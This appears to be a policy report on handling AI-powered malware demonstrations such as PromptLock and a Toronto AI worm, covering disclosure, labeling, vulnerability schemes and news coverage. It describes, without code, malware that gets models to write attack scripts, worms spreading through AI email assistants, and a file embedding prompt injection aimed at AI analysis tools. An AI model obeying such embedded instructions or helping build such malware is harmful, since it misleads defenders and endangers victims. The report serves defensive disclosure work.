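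Schneier (2026) argues in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that an AI agent can find a flaw from just a rumour that it exists. The post quotes a developer who did this before the public patch was available. Chainguard had much the same experience a month later.

Those who defend a slower process worry mostly about the people who write the fixes. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues on Red Hat's behalf that speed cannot replace a process based on human judgement and trust. Before AI was a factor, Seifried (2012) had already warned in a mailing-list discussion, *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*, that stricter demands on volunteers could harm users more than a few early leaks. AI has added to that burden. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports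 that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce.

When Project Zero consulted vendors, they also objected that a strict deadline might make them fix its findings before more dangerous flaws reported by others. They added that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is shortening its limit in stages partly because of these concerns.

Anand is right that researchers can no longer assume they are alone in finding a flaw, but Anand chose the examples, and they don't show how long a typical secret lasts. The PHP flaw stayed secret for ten weeks even though at least three groups had found it and nearly 100 vendors eventually prepared for the release. Ten honest researchers could also find a flaw before any criminal does. The evidence for shorter deadlines is strongest when the maintainers have enough staff and can deliver a fix directly to users, and much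 weaker for a volunteer project whose fix has to pass through dozens of other organisations.

In May 2026, developers of the software project Wasmtime discussed keeping a permanent list of companies to warn early. Fallin and Schneidereit (2026) worried that such a list would naturally grow. Adding a company to the list helps it prepare but also makes a leak more likely.

### Warning people about an attack they cannot patch

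For a capability demonstration, the most useful lesson from PHP is that some defenders could act before they had a patch, because companies that filter web traffic needed only to know what an attack looked like. OpenAI's plan offers a way to choose whom to tell, based on each organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the information its work requires. A team with a new kind of AI-directed malware would probably tell three kinds of organisation.

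The team should notify antivirus companies first. It can send them the hashes of its files, the program's prompts, the name it plans to give the program in its paper, and a contact. The companies can then write detection rules and recognise a stray copy, which ESET had no way to do with NYU's program. The message takes almost no effort to send and, if it leaves out working code, gives attackers little if it leaks.

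A developer that runs its model on its own servers can respond to a disclosure by searching for similar requests, closing accounts and training the model to refuse. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall existing copies, but it can test whether its next version makes the attack easier and decide what to do before releasing it. Researchers should therefore inform open-weight developers too, even if the paper doesn't name the model.

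National cyber agencies can compare the demonstration with attacks that are still confidential, and they can warn hospitals, schools and utilities that don't read research papers. They can also help correct exaggerated reports, as the German, Dutch and Japanese officials did with PHP2Shell. But many governments also carry out cyberattacks, so a researcher who gives an agency working code may be helping an attacker as well as a defender. An agency would usually need only a description and test results, not the code, to issue a warning.

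The Toronto team's consultation with Canadian science, security and defence bodies is the one clear case of researchers trying something like coordinated disclosure. The team turned to people with access to confidential information, and did so early enough to affect what it published. By the team's account, though, the consultation was mainly about what to put in the paper. Coordinated disclosure would also have given antivirus companies the worm's traces and time to test their products before the news coverage, which a future team could do alongside a similar consultation.

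It would also need a deadline, and Project Zero's new rule fits well. A promise to publish a fixed number of days after the first warning doesn't depend on a patch, so a research team could make the same promise about a capability demonstration. With no vendor to pressure, the deadline would instead give the recipients time to prepare and assure the researchers that nobody could delay publication forever.

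Thirty days would be a sensible starting point for the wait before publication, although no study has tested any particular length. An antivirus company can write a rule for a known program quickly, and a longer wait would achieve little if defenders had nothing specific to do. Others could also discover the method in the meantime, since the Toronto team was not the only one working on self-replicating AI. The researchers should publish sooner if a copy leaks or if someone uses a similar method in a real attack. They could also publish early if all the recipients say they are ready.

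The disclosure deadline should apply to the warning, the measurements and the advice to defenders, but not automatically to the code, which may be just as useful to a criminal thirty days later. The team could set a date to review whether to release the code, and explain its decision after each review.

### China's rules on publishing vulnerabilities

Everything described so far is voluntary, but China has made much of it law. In July 2021 its industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, which took effect that September. The regulations require companies that learn of a flaw in their own products to report it to the industry ministry within two days.

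Article 9 bars anyone from publishing a vulnerability before the vendor has offered a fix, unless they have discussed it with the vendor and the two ministries have assessed the case. Publishers must release protective advice at the same time. They may not publish or supply programs made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that endanger network security, deliberately exaggerate a vulnerability's dangers, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor.

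Parts of China's rules resemble good practice elsewhere, and the ban on exaggeration addresses a harm that the USENIX rules overlook. The main criticism concerns the mandatory reports to the government. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the industry ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. The state could therefore use a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* suggested that a rise in Chinese state groups' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rules' first year. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the attackers got those flaws from mandatory reports.

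Critics also worry that the rules discourage researchers from working with people abroad. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry complained that Alibaba had not promptly told the government as well.

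The rules would fit capability demonstrations poorly because they cover vulnerabilities in particular products. The Toronto worm exploits such vulnerabilities, so the ban on exploit programs might apply to its code. The NYU ransomware doesn't need a vulnerability, and neither that ban nor the ban on exaggeration clearly covers it. A government could widen the wording, but it would then have to decide what counts as exaggerating the danger of an attack that nobody has yet used. In the first week of PHP2Shell, experienced security companies got that judgement wrong and corrected themselves within days. If officials could have penalised them for errors that looked deliberate, they might have corrected fewer mistakes in public or waited longer to warn anyone.

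## How artifacts and records can be labeled

Advance warning to antivirus companies helps only if an analyst who later finds a copy of the program can connect it with the warning. A provenance label lets the analyst do this. A complete label includes who made the program, why they made it, and whether anyone has used it in an attack. Researchers can write the maker and original purpose into the file because these never change. Whether anyone has used the program in an attack can change, so that information belongs in a record that someone keeps up to date, such as an entry in a threat database.

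### The EICAR test file

Since the 1990s, the antivirus industry has had one label that everybody recognises, the EICAR test file. Customers wanted to check that their antivirus software was running, but testing it with a real virus was dangerous. EICAR, a European association of antivirus researchers, worked with CARO, the group behind the 1991 naming scheme, on a harmless substitute. The file is a 68-character program for the old operating system DOS that only displays a line identifying it as a test file. Antivirus products block it as if it were a virus and usually report it under a name that includes "EICAR".

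The label works mainly because the companies agreed on it in advance, so analysts don't have to guess what the file is. Criminals can't hide an attack in a labeled file, because the 68 characters must come first and only blank characters may follow them, up to a total length of 128. The products block the file anyway, so their protection doesn't depend on the label being accurate. Anyone who reads the alert can see from the name that there is nothing to worry about.

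Researchers could agree with antivirus companies beforehand on a standard line of text to label their prototypes. The companies could keep blocking labeled files, because the label wouldn't make working ransomware harmless, and criminals would add it to their own files if products let through every file that contained it. A team could also publish a harmless companion to its prototype, such as a file that contains invented prompts but can't send them to a model. Defenders could use it to check whether their products look for prompts at all.

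The table separates the labels that people already use from those that are only suggestions.

| Place | In use | Only a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the file | Names and messages that some authors choose to add | A standard research notice with a contact and a way to check it |
| VirusTotal | Public comments and private scanning | A verified mark for files that researchers have claimed |
| Detection name | Types such as "HackTool" | A modifier for research prototypes |
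| Paper or report | Hash lists in security companies' reports | A hash list in every academic paper about working malware |
| Antivirus companies | Ways for outsiders to submit files | A signed register of research files |
| Threat databases | Categories for vulnerabilities, techniques and events | A separate field for who made a program and why |

### A notice inside the file

Analysts often begin by extracting the readable text from a suspicious file, so they would quickly find a notice placed in that text. The notice should name the institution, state that the program is a research prototype and give a contact who can answer within hours. Analysts also need a way to verify it. Bootkitty's file listed its possible authors, but ESET could not confirm that the names were genuine. The notice could give the address of a page on the university's website that lists the file's hash. Someone who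 copied the notice into another program could not add that program's hash to the page.

If a model writes the attack code, one notice may not be enough. PromptLock requests new scripts on every run, and a defender who found only one of those scripts would see no mention of NYU. The program could add a fixed comment to each script before running it. But researchers should keep the notice out of the prompts. A model may refuse less often if the prompt includes the notice, and the experiment would then not show how often a criminal would be refused.

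Analysts also use language models to examine suspicious files, and malware authors have tried to exploit this. Check Point Research found a prototype called Skynet on VirusTotal that contained instructions apparently meant to make such a model classify the file as harmless. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tested, according to PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*. Still, an analysis tool should treat a research notice in a file as an unconfirmed claim, because the file's creator could have written anything in it.

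### Comments and private scanning on VirusTotal

Anyone who opens a file's VirusTotal report can see its public comments, but a comment applies only to that exact file. If the team recompiles the program, the new copy gets a separate report without the comment. An analyst who downloads files in bulk may never open the report. Anyone can write a comment, so the analyst still has to contact the supposed maker to confirm it.

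Private scanning is better when a team only wants to know how security tools classify its prototype, though if the prototype is clearly malicious, this means going against VirusTotal's advice to upload such files publicly.

Even when researchers scan a file privately, testing an antivirus product on a laboratory computer can leak a copy, because many products automatically send suspicious files to the vendor. Researchers can turn this feature off or disconnect the computer from the internet, although some products detect less without a connection. If a realistic test requires sharing the file, the researchers should tell the vendor first.

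### Detection names

The detection name spreads further than any other label because it appears in customers' alerts. ESET calls the Linux version of the NYU program Linux/Filecoder.PromptLock.A and the Windows version WinGo/Filecoder.PromptLock.A. Its post lists the seven files under these names and describes each as a "PromptLock sample", even though an update higher in the post explains their origin. ESET could easily have changed that description to "NYU research prototype" without affecting anybody's security software.

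Some companies already include more than a program's behaviour in its detection name. Kaspersky uses the prefix "not-a-virus" for advertising software and for legitimate tools that criminals may abuse. Microsoft uses the type "HackTool" for Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows. A French researcher wrote Mimikatz partly to demonstrate a weakness, and criminals have used it for years. Companies could similarly add a suffix for research prototypes.

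Labeling a prototype as research in its detection name would probably be a mistake. A good detection rule catches modified copies as well as the original, so if a criminal adapted the prototype, the victim's alert would still label it as research. It is safer for the name to describe what the program does, as it does now, and for a separate record to give the origin of one exact file.

### A signed register of research files

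Security companies often list the hashes of the files they discuss so that others can find the same files. If academic papers did this too, a reader could compare the NYU team's list with ESET's and see whether the files were identical. That would be much more precise than ESET's statement that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples.

However, a list in a paper comes too late if somebody finds the program before publication, as happened with PromptLock. Researchers could register the hashes privately instead:

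1. The team calculates a hash for every working copy it builds.
2. It puts the hashes in a short record with the program's name, maker, purpose, contact and date.
3. It adds a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key on the university's website.
4. It sends the record to antivirus companies before it uploads the program or gives anyone a copy.
5. The companies continue to block the files, but their analysts see the record when a copy arrives.
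6. The team updates the record if it builds a new version or learns that somebody has misused the program.

If ESET had held such a record in August 2025, Cherepanov could have called NYU before announcing anything. The signature makes it harder for a criminal to register malware in a university's name. It shows only that someone with the university's key made the record, so a stolen key or a dishonest researcher could still deceive the companies. But a false record would not help the malware evade defences, because the companies would keep blocking it.

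ESET's list uses an older hash called SHA-1. Since 2017, researchers have known how to build two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest team could use this technique to register a harmless program and keep a malicious one with the same hash. An outsider could not use it to match a hash that NYU had already published. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind, so a register should use it instead.

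A hash identifies only exact copies of a program. This is inconvenient for a team that changes its program every day, but it also makes the register hard to abuse, because a program no longer matches the record once a criminal has altered it.

### Schemes that label vulnerabilities

Three of the best-known official schemes can't include PromptLock because they classify vulnerabilities. One is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains. It scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. As FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains, part of the score depends on circumstances that change over time, including whether anyone has published or used an exploit. Version 4.0 calls this exploit maturity and gives it these values:

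- **Attacked:** somebody has reported an attack on the flaw, successful or not, or tools that simplify exploitation are available, publicly or privately.
- **Proof-of-Concept:** exploit code is public, but there are no known attacks and no known public tools that simplify exploitation.
- **Unreported:** there is no known public exploit code, no known attack and no known public tool.
- **Not Defined:** there is not enough reliable information to choose another value.

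The default value for exploit maturity in CVSS is "Not Defined". Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a CVSS calculator, quotes FIRST's rule that this value counts the same as "Attacked", so missing information makes a flaw look more urgent. A PoC that researchers keep private doesn't move a flaw from "Unreported" to "Proof-of-Concept", because only public code counts.

Under the final standard, a tool that makes exploitation easy is enough for a vulnerability to be labeled "Attacked", even if nobody has reported an attack. Some early summaries suggested a narrower definition. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, which discussed a preview, described "Attacked" as meaning that threat actors had used the vulnerability in the wild.

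The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that federal civilian agencies must fix by set dates. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for inclusion. The flaw must have a number in the public CVE list, reliable evidence must show that someone has exploited it in the wild, and users must have a clear action to take, such as installing an update.

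CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. The definition includes failed attempts if the attacker meant to succeed, but excludes scanning, security research and proofs of concept. CISA also states that a public proof of concept doesn't automatically mean anyone has used or will use it. This report's meaning of "in the wild" is very close to CISA's definition, which is the clearest official rule against treating a prototype as an attack.

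CISA also settles how to classify break-ins to decoy servers, which caused trouble with PHP2Shell. It counts them as attempts, even if the malicious code runs, because the attacker gets no real information from the target. A flaw can therefore enter the KEV catalogue without a known victim, so journalists should report an entry as evidence that attackers are trying to use the flaw and look for separate evidence that they have succeeded.

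The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one with "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" in a system without the owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes how the law makes reporting these vulnerabilities mandatory. Manufacturers have had to report them since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

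The EU definition requires a malicious actor, so an honest researcher's test doesn't qualify. *Actively exploited vulnerability*, a guide to the law, reaches the same conclusion. It also quotes an explanatory passage about a security breach affecting users or other people, which makes it less clear that a failed attempt or a break-in on a decoy would count. Evidence of either could put a flaw in the American catalogue without requiring its manufacturer to report it in Europe.

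The Act also lets a company show a product at a trade fair before it meets the security requirements, as long as a "visible sign" states that the product doesn't meet them and is not yet for sale. A company that releases unfinished software for a limited period of testing must include a similar sign. The rule is meant to protect customers from insecure products and would not normally cover a university's attack program, but it is a precedent for allowing prototypes on the condition that they are labeled.

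### Schemes that label attacks and events

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, keeps a catalogue of attacks involving AI systems. The catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), classifies each case study as an "exercise" or an "incident". It lists Morris II, a worm that researchers built to spread through AI email assistants, as an exercise, and SesameOp, malware that received a spy's commands through an OpenAI service, as an incident.

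The boundary between "exercise" and "incident" is less consistent than the names suggest. An exercise can affect people outside the research team. In one, a researcher set up accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the names of real companies, and people from those companies asked to join. In another, researchers uploaded a model trained to give a false answer, and ordinary users could have downloaded it. An incident also doesn't always involve a criminal. MITRE uses that label for a case in which researchers at a security company got into the private code of Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software.

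Skynet illustrates the problem of labeling a file when nobody knows who made it. MITRE describes it as a prototype found "in the wild" and classifies it as an incident by an unknown actor. Yet the evidence is a file on VirusTotal, and the program only displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. PromptLock was in much the same position on 26 August 2025. If MITRE had added it that day, it would probably have labeled it an "incident", then changed the label to "exercise" after NYU's explanation. A third category for files of unknown origin would have prevented that mistake.

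ATLAS also grades the evidence for each attack technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "technique maturity." A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that lets defenders separate emerging techniques from mature ones.

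These grades help show whether anyone has really used a technique, but they apply to the technique and not to a particular program. LAMEHUG and PromptLock both ask an open-weight model to write code during an attack. Attackers distributed LAMEHUG from a compromised email account, as Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reports, but PromptLock has no known victim. If ATLAS grades their shared method "realized" because of LAMEHUG, that grade doesn't mean PromptLock has been used in a real attack.

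MITRE has a separate, more general catalogue of the behaviour of attackers and their software, called ATT&CK. Its entry *LAMEHUG (S9035)* lists what the program can do, such as collecting information about a network's users. Defenders need this list whoever made the program, but it can't replace a statement about whether anyone has used the program.

The OECD monitors news about AI and separates incidents from hazards. An incident is an event in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, for example to people, property or human rights, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. The OECD entry for the PromptLock ransomware is labeled "AI hazard". An AI system wrote the explanation for the label, which is that PromptLock was a proof of concept and had caused no actual harm but could cause significant harm if used maliciously.

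The entry also contains five news articles, each with its own label, and two are labeled incidents. One was published on 6 September 2025, three days after ESET's correction, under the headline "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered". According to the attached explanation, the program "directly causes harm through cybercrime". The other article seems to have covered AI ransomware more broadly. The label on the whole entry is right, but anyone counting the article labels would find two incidents when none had occurred. A person should check the articles against one another before the OECD publishes their labels.

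### PromptLock in each scheme

The table shows how each scheme treats PromptLock. "Actual" means the label exists, and "Inferred" means the label follows from the scheme's rules or from similar cases.

| Scheme | What it labels | PromptLock's label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | A vulnerability | None, because it has no vulnerability to score | Inferred |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | An exploited vulnerability | None, because it meets none of the three conditions | Inferred |
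| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in a product | None, for the same reason as CVSS | Inferred |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack involving an AI system | Exercise, but probably incident before NYU came forward | Inferred |
| MITRE ATLAS technique maturity | A technique | None for the program, only for the techniques it uses | Inferred |
| OECD monitor | An event involving AI | AI hazard | Actual |
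| ESET's detection name | A file | Filecoder.PromptLock.A | Actual |
| Google's 2025 review | A malware family | Experimental | Actual |

Google's "experimental" is the most useful of these labels for a defender because it describes the malware's stage of development. The OECD's "hazard" is correct but could equally describe a dangerous flaw in a chatbot. No scheme in the table has a field for who made the program and why, and the three that governments and companies use most to set priorities do not cover PromptLock.

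Companies' own records can make an artifact's origin clearer or more confusing. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, an entry in a library of detection rules, begins by calling PromptLock "a proof-of-concept ransomware identified by ESET". That is accurate, but the entry could also have named NYU as the program's source.

A record by the cloud security company Aviatrix instead describes an intrusion. It suggests that the attacker got in by phishing or through an exposed cloud system, then stole files, encrypted data and disrupted a business. It also lists regulations the victim might have broken. No such attack is publicly known. Raz and colleagues built no way into a victim's computer, so Aviatrix appears to have added one because real ransomware needs one. A required field for the victim, with "none known" as a possible answer, might have exposed the mistake.

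### Fake proofs of concept

People can also overestimate what a PoC shows. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, disclosed a flaw that became known as React2Shell. It let attackers run commands on many web servers without logging in. Supposed exploits quickly appeared on GitHub. The security company Trend Micro counted about 145 and found that most did not trigger the flaw. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned that many worked only if a website's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors.

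These fake proofs of concept could mislead defenders. Someone who tried one on a vulnerable server and saw it fail might conclude that the server was safe. Amazon's cloud security team also found demonstration code that would remain exploitable after the official patch, so anyone who tested that code after patching might conclude that the patch didn't work. The fakes also wasted attackers' time. Amazon watched one attacker send 116 requests over 52 minutes while trying to get an exploit to work.

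React2Shell was a real danger, and a defender who dismissed it because the early exploit code was fake would have made a serious mistake. Amazon saw state-linked Chinese groups attempting attacks within hours of the disclosure, and a working exploit soon became public. Useless exploits were still a problem ten months later, when they appeared for PHP2Shell.

Testing an exploit on both an unmodified copy of the vulnerable software and the patched version catches most fakes, because a genuine exploit should work on the first and fail on the second. Anyone who publishes an exploit could state the exact versions, the settings and both results at the top of the page. An author could lie, but another researcher could repeat the test in minutes. Until someone has done so, databases shouldn't treat a GitHub page as evidence of a working PoC, because a fake could raise a flaw's CVSS score by moving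 it from "Unreported" to "Proof-of-Concept".

Capability demonstrations have no patched version for comparison, and saying only that one "works" is not enough when the result depends on the model, as it does with the NYU prototype. The label should give the model, the conditions and the number of successful runs. It should also list the parts of an attack that the researchers left out. Such a list would have made it harder to include an invented phishing attack in the Aviatrix record.

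### Objections to labels

Criminals could copy a research notice, and some surely would if it helped them. To make copying useless, an analyst should believe a notice only after finding the exact file in a signed record or hearing from the institution, and security software should ignore the notice completely. A false notice might still lead an analyst to make an unnecessary phone call, but that is a minor harm compared with a false alarm that spreads around the world.

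Criminals can also remove a label when they reuse code. In 2015 the Turkish researcher Utku Sen published Hidden Tear, a simple ransomware program, on GitHub for educational purposes. Criminals soon built real ransomware from it despite Sen's warnings. Labels cannot prevent this. They identify the researchers' own copies, but an analyst cannot infer who made a file from its lack of a label. For the same reason, the record of a prototype needs updating after somebody misuses the code.

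A more serious worry is that defenders will see the word "research" and ignore a dangerous file. A prototype that encrypts files will do the same damage whoever wrote it, and if it turns up on a hospital's computer, somebody must have put it there. Antivirus companies should therefore show the record only as background and never lower the severity of an alert because of it. Defenders already treat an unexpected copy of Mimikatz as a sign of an intrusion, even though they know a researcher wrote it. There is no research on how defenders would react to a provenance label, so it would be worth testing the wording with them first.

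Labels can also reveal who wrote a paper under anonymous review. A contact address reveals the authors' university, and a reviewer could search for a hash on VirusTotal and find a comment with the team's name. During review, the notice and any public comment could give the conference as the contact instead. The signed record can still name the authors because it goes only to antivirus companies. Some employees of those companies also review papers, so the companies would have to keep the record from them, or the conference would have to assign the paper to other reviewers.

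## How demonstrations reach the news

Labels help the analysts who handle a file, but most defenders first hear about a prototype from a headline. The news usually starts in a paper or technical post, then goes through a press release or social media thread and at least one newsroom. Everyone shortens it at each step, and qualifications are easy to cut because the story still makes sense without them.

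### What reporters wrote about PromptLock

ESET was the source for all the early stories about PromptLock. The company's research post, ESET (2025), said in its second paragraph that nobody had seen the program in an attack, but many reporters worked from ESET's six-post thread on X. The first post, which Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reproduced, announced the first known AI-powered ransomware and described how it worked. ESET mentioned only in a later post that it might be a proof of concept, so anybody who shared just the first post left that out. ESET's press release the next day called PromptLock a proof of concept but didn't mention that nobody had seen it in an attack.

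Most reporters found the qualification anyway, and some put it in or near the headline. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock* had it in the line below the headline. BleepingComputer's story, which survives in Digitpatrox's repost, *Experimental PromptLock ransomware uses AI to encrypt, steal data*, had "experimental" as the first word of its headline. The opening sentence of PCMag's story, reposted by Jasper_The_Rasper (2025) as *Mysterious 'PromptLock' Ransomware Is Harnessing OpenAI's Model*, left open whether the purpose was malicious "or simply research". Ali (2025) used "prototype" in the headline *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs* before NYU had explained anything.

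CyberScoop's article and *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) both used the phrase "in the wild" in their first sentences. The web address of CyberInsider's article contains "discovered in the wild", although the article suggests that the program may have been an experiment. ESET had used the phrase on X only to describe what PromptLock probably was not. Some security specialists say that a file was found in the wild if it turned up anywhere outside its maker's laboratory, so these writers may have meant only that PromptLock was on VirusTotal, but most readers would have taken the phrase to mean that criminals were using it.

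TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* used the subheading "Use in the wild" for a passage saying that nobody had yet seen PromptLock target victims in the wild. The Stack reported almost the same facts under the opposite headline, *AI ransomware discovery not a cause for concern... yet*. It quoted ESET researcher Cherepanov as saying that the program posed no serious threat. ESET's press release quoted him only on how dangerous such programs could become.

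Later coverage can also restore a qualification that earlier coverage left out. Tom's Hardware never mentioned a proof of concept and wrote about "ransomware operators" as if they existed. PC Gamer's *Oh goody, the 'first known AI-powered ransomware' has been discovered* credited Tom's Hardware for the story, but its writer also looked at ESET's posts and added that the ransomware was a proof of concept. The news digest Threat Beat, by contrast, reprinted only the top of CyberScoop's article, which included the phrase "in the wild" but none of the text that corrected it.

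The table adds two more early stories, from The Hacker News (2025) and ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*.

| Outlet | Wording at the top | Where it said "proof of concept" | After NYU came forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop | "in the wild" | Seventh paragraph | New story |
| Tom's Hardware | "Hackers finally discover a practical use" | Nowhere | New story |
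| TechRadar | "we should all be worried" | Second paragraph | No visible correction |
| CyberInsider | "discovered in the wild" (web address) | Third paragraph | No visible correction |
| PC Gamer | "has been discovered" | Near the end | No visible correction |
| ITPro | "could be the first" | Ninth paragraph | No visible correction |
| The Stack | "not a cause for concern... yet" | Fourth paragraph | No visible correction |
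| SecurityWeek | "Emerges" | Line below the headline | New story |
| PCMag | "malicious purposes or simply research" | Line below the headline | New story |
| BleepingComputer | "Experimental" | Under "Just a demo for now" | Repost mentions an early claim of authorship |
| The Hacker News | "ransomware variant" | Sixth paragraph | Updated the original on 3 September |
| Infosecurity Magazine | "reportedly a world-first" | Third paragraph | Updated the original on 5 September |

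Eleven of the twelve outlets told their readers that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept, though often too far down the article to help someone who read only the top. The usual complaint that the press hid this qualification is wrong. These outlets aren't a random sample, and most specialise in technology or security, so general newspapers may have done worse.

### The corrections

BleepingComputer reported that after ESET's announcement, a security researcher, whom it did not name, had claimed PromptLock as their project and said it had somehow leaked. Anyone who followed up on that claim might have learned the program's origin days before ESET confirmed it.

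NYU also issued a press release on 28 August, which its *Cybersecurity News and Insights* lists as "large language models can execute complete ransomware attacks autonomously". The title doesn't mention PromptLock, so a reporter searching for that name could easily have missed the release. The title also makes the prototype seem more finished than it was, since an attacker would still have had to get it onto the victim's computer. The abstract by Raz and colleagues also describes a model carrying out the whole attack, so the press office didn't invent the strong wording. But the abstract calls the program a "research prototype", and the press release's title omits that description.

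The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine corrected their original articles, which helps people who later find them through a search engine. Both put the update at the bottom and left the opening unchanged. CyberScoop, Tom's Hardware, SecurityWeek and PCMag published new stories instead. PCMag's headline, as the OECD lists it, said that PromptLock was "Just a Research Project, But It's Still Disturbing". A new story can reach people who have already read the old one, but people who find the old page won't be directed to the new story unless somebody adds a link. The best correction would include both a new story and a sentence above the first paragraph of the original article.

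The mistaken idea that ESET had been fooled, which some corrections repeated, came from NYU. Raz made this claim in the university's press release, according to Washington Square News, and The Hacker News and iTnews quoted Raz making it. Infosecurity Magazine's update refers to an "initial belief it was criminal malware", although the article's third paragraph reports that ESET thought it was a proof of concept. The reporters could have spotted the contradiction, but they were repeating what the program's makers had told the press.

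Some coverage kept the old wording after NYU researchers had acknowledged developing the program. SC Media's short item on the acknowledgement, *Novel PromptLock ransomware developed by NYU researchers*, calls it the "first-ever" AI-powered ransomware ESET had discovered, a stronger claim than ESET's "first known". *The Very First AI-Powered Ransomware Is Here* (Madgula, 2025) appeared more than three weeks after ESET's update, and its summary calls the danger "very much the reality".

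### The Toronto worm

The Toronto team announced its own work, so reporters knew from the start who had built the worm. The headlines in iTnews and The Star both began by mentioning researchers or scientists. Some of the coverage overstated the threat, with headlines suggesting that such a worm "might be unstoppable".

That phrase has some basis, because nobody can switch the worm off from one place. But that doesn't mean nobody can stop it. Even on an undefended test network, the worm copied itself to only 62 percent of the machines after a week, and Guan and colleagues say that dividing up the network would substantially limit the worm.

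An outside study, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also describes the evidence for stealth as weaker. A worm that doesn't hide is easier to find and remove. The headline "AI worm spreads through undefended test network" would have been accurate and still alarming.

### Where exaggeration starts in health news

Nobody seems to have measured systematically where exaggeration enters security news, but researchers have done so for health news. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

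| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The pattern suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists is already in the press release. The study can't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because an exciting result might tempt a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. It also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so it would have missed any in the article itself.

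Rachel Adams and colleagues followed this with a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, in *BMC Medicine* in 2019. Nine press offices at universities, journals and research funders supplied 312 press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. They left the first group alone. For the second, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For the third, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. For the fourth, they suggested both changes. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

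When the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, 56 percent of news headlines matched the evidence in the groups whose press releases were meant to match it, against 52 percent in the other groups. This difference probably understates the effect, because press officers could reject the suggested wording and many in the other groups also wrote more cautiously. When the researchers instead compared press releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60 and 32 percent. That comparison loses the main advantage of randomisation, because press officers who chose careful wording may also have had studies that were easier to report carefully.

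More cautious press releases didn't seem to get less coverage. In the groups as originally assigned, 55 percent of press releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested a more careful headline and claim. Sumner and colleagues had also found little evidence that exaggeration increased coverage. But even when a press release explained the limits on what could be concluded about cause and effect, only about 20 percent of the news stories did.

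In 2018 Britain's Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientists and evidence, began promoting a labeling system for press releases about medical and biological research. The Academy of Medical Sciences had recommended the idea. A short line at the top of the release gives the type of study, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether it was done on people, animals or cells. A reporter with little time can then see that a promising treatment has been tried only in mice. The labels are voluntary, and no trial appears to have shown that they change what journalists write.

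### How far this applies to security

PromptLock only partly fits the health findings. ESET's press release included the phrase "the first AI-powered ransomware", and NYU's included the claim that experts had been deceived. But some reporters added "in the wild" themselves, a description ESET had not used for the program. News stories also kept ESET's main qualification, "proof of concept", far more often than they kept caveats about cause and effect in the health trial, perhaps because the phrase is short and interesting to readers.

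Security reporters may also have less to check a claim against than health reporters do. Sumner and colleagues could compare every press release with a journal article, and a careful health reporter can often catch an exaggeration by reading the paper. When a security company announces a discovery, its own blog post may be the only account, and the file, the customer records and the name of any victim may all be confidential.

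The labels would be easy to adapt. ESET's could have read "Sample from a public collection. Maker unknown. No known victims," and NYU's "Research prototype. Tested on the team's own machines. Not peer reviewed." Neither label would have made its story less interesting, and the health trial gives some reason to think they wouldn't have reduced coverage. They would work best in the headline or first sentence of the press release, since a reporter in a hurry may copy those and skip a separate label.

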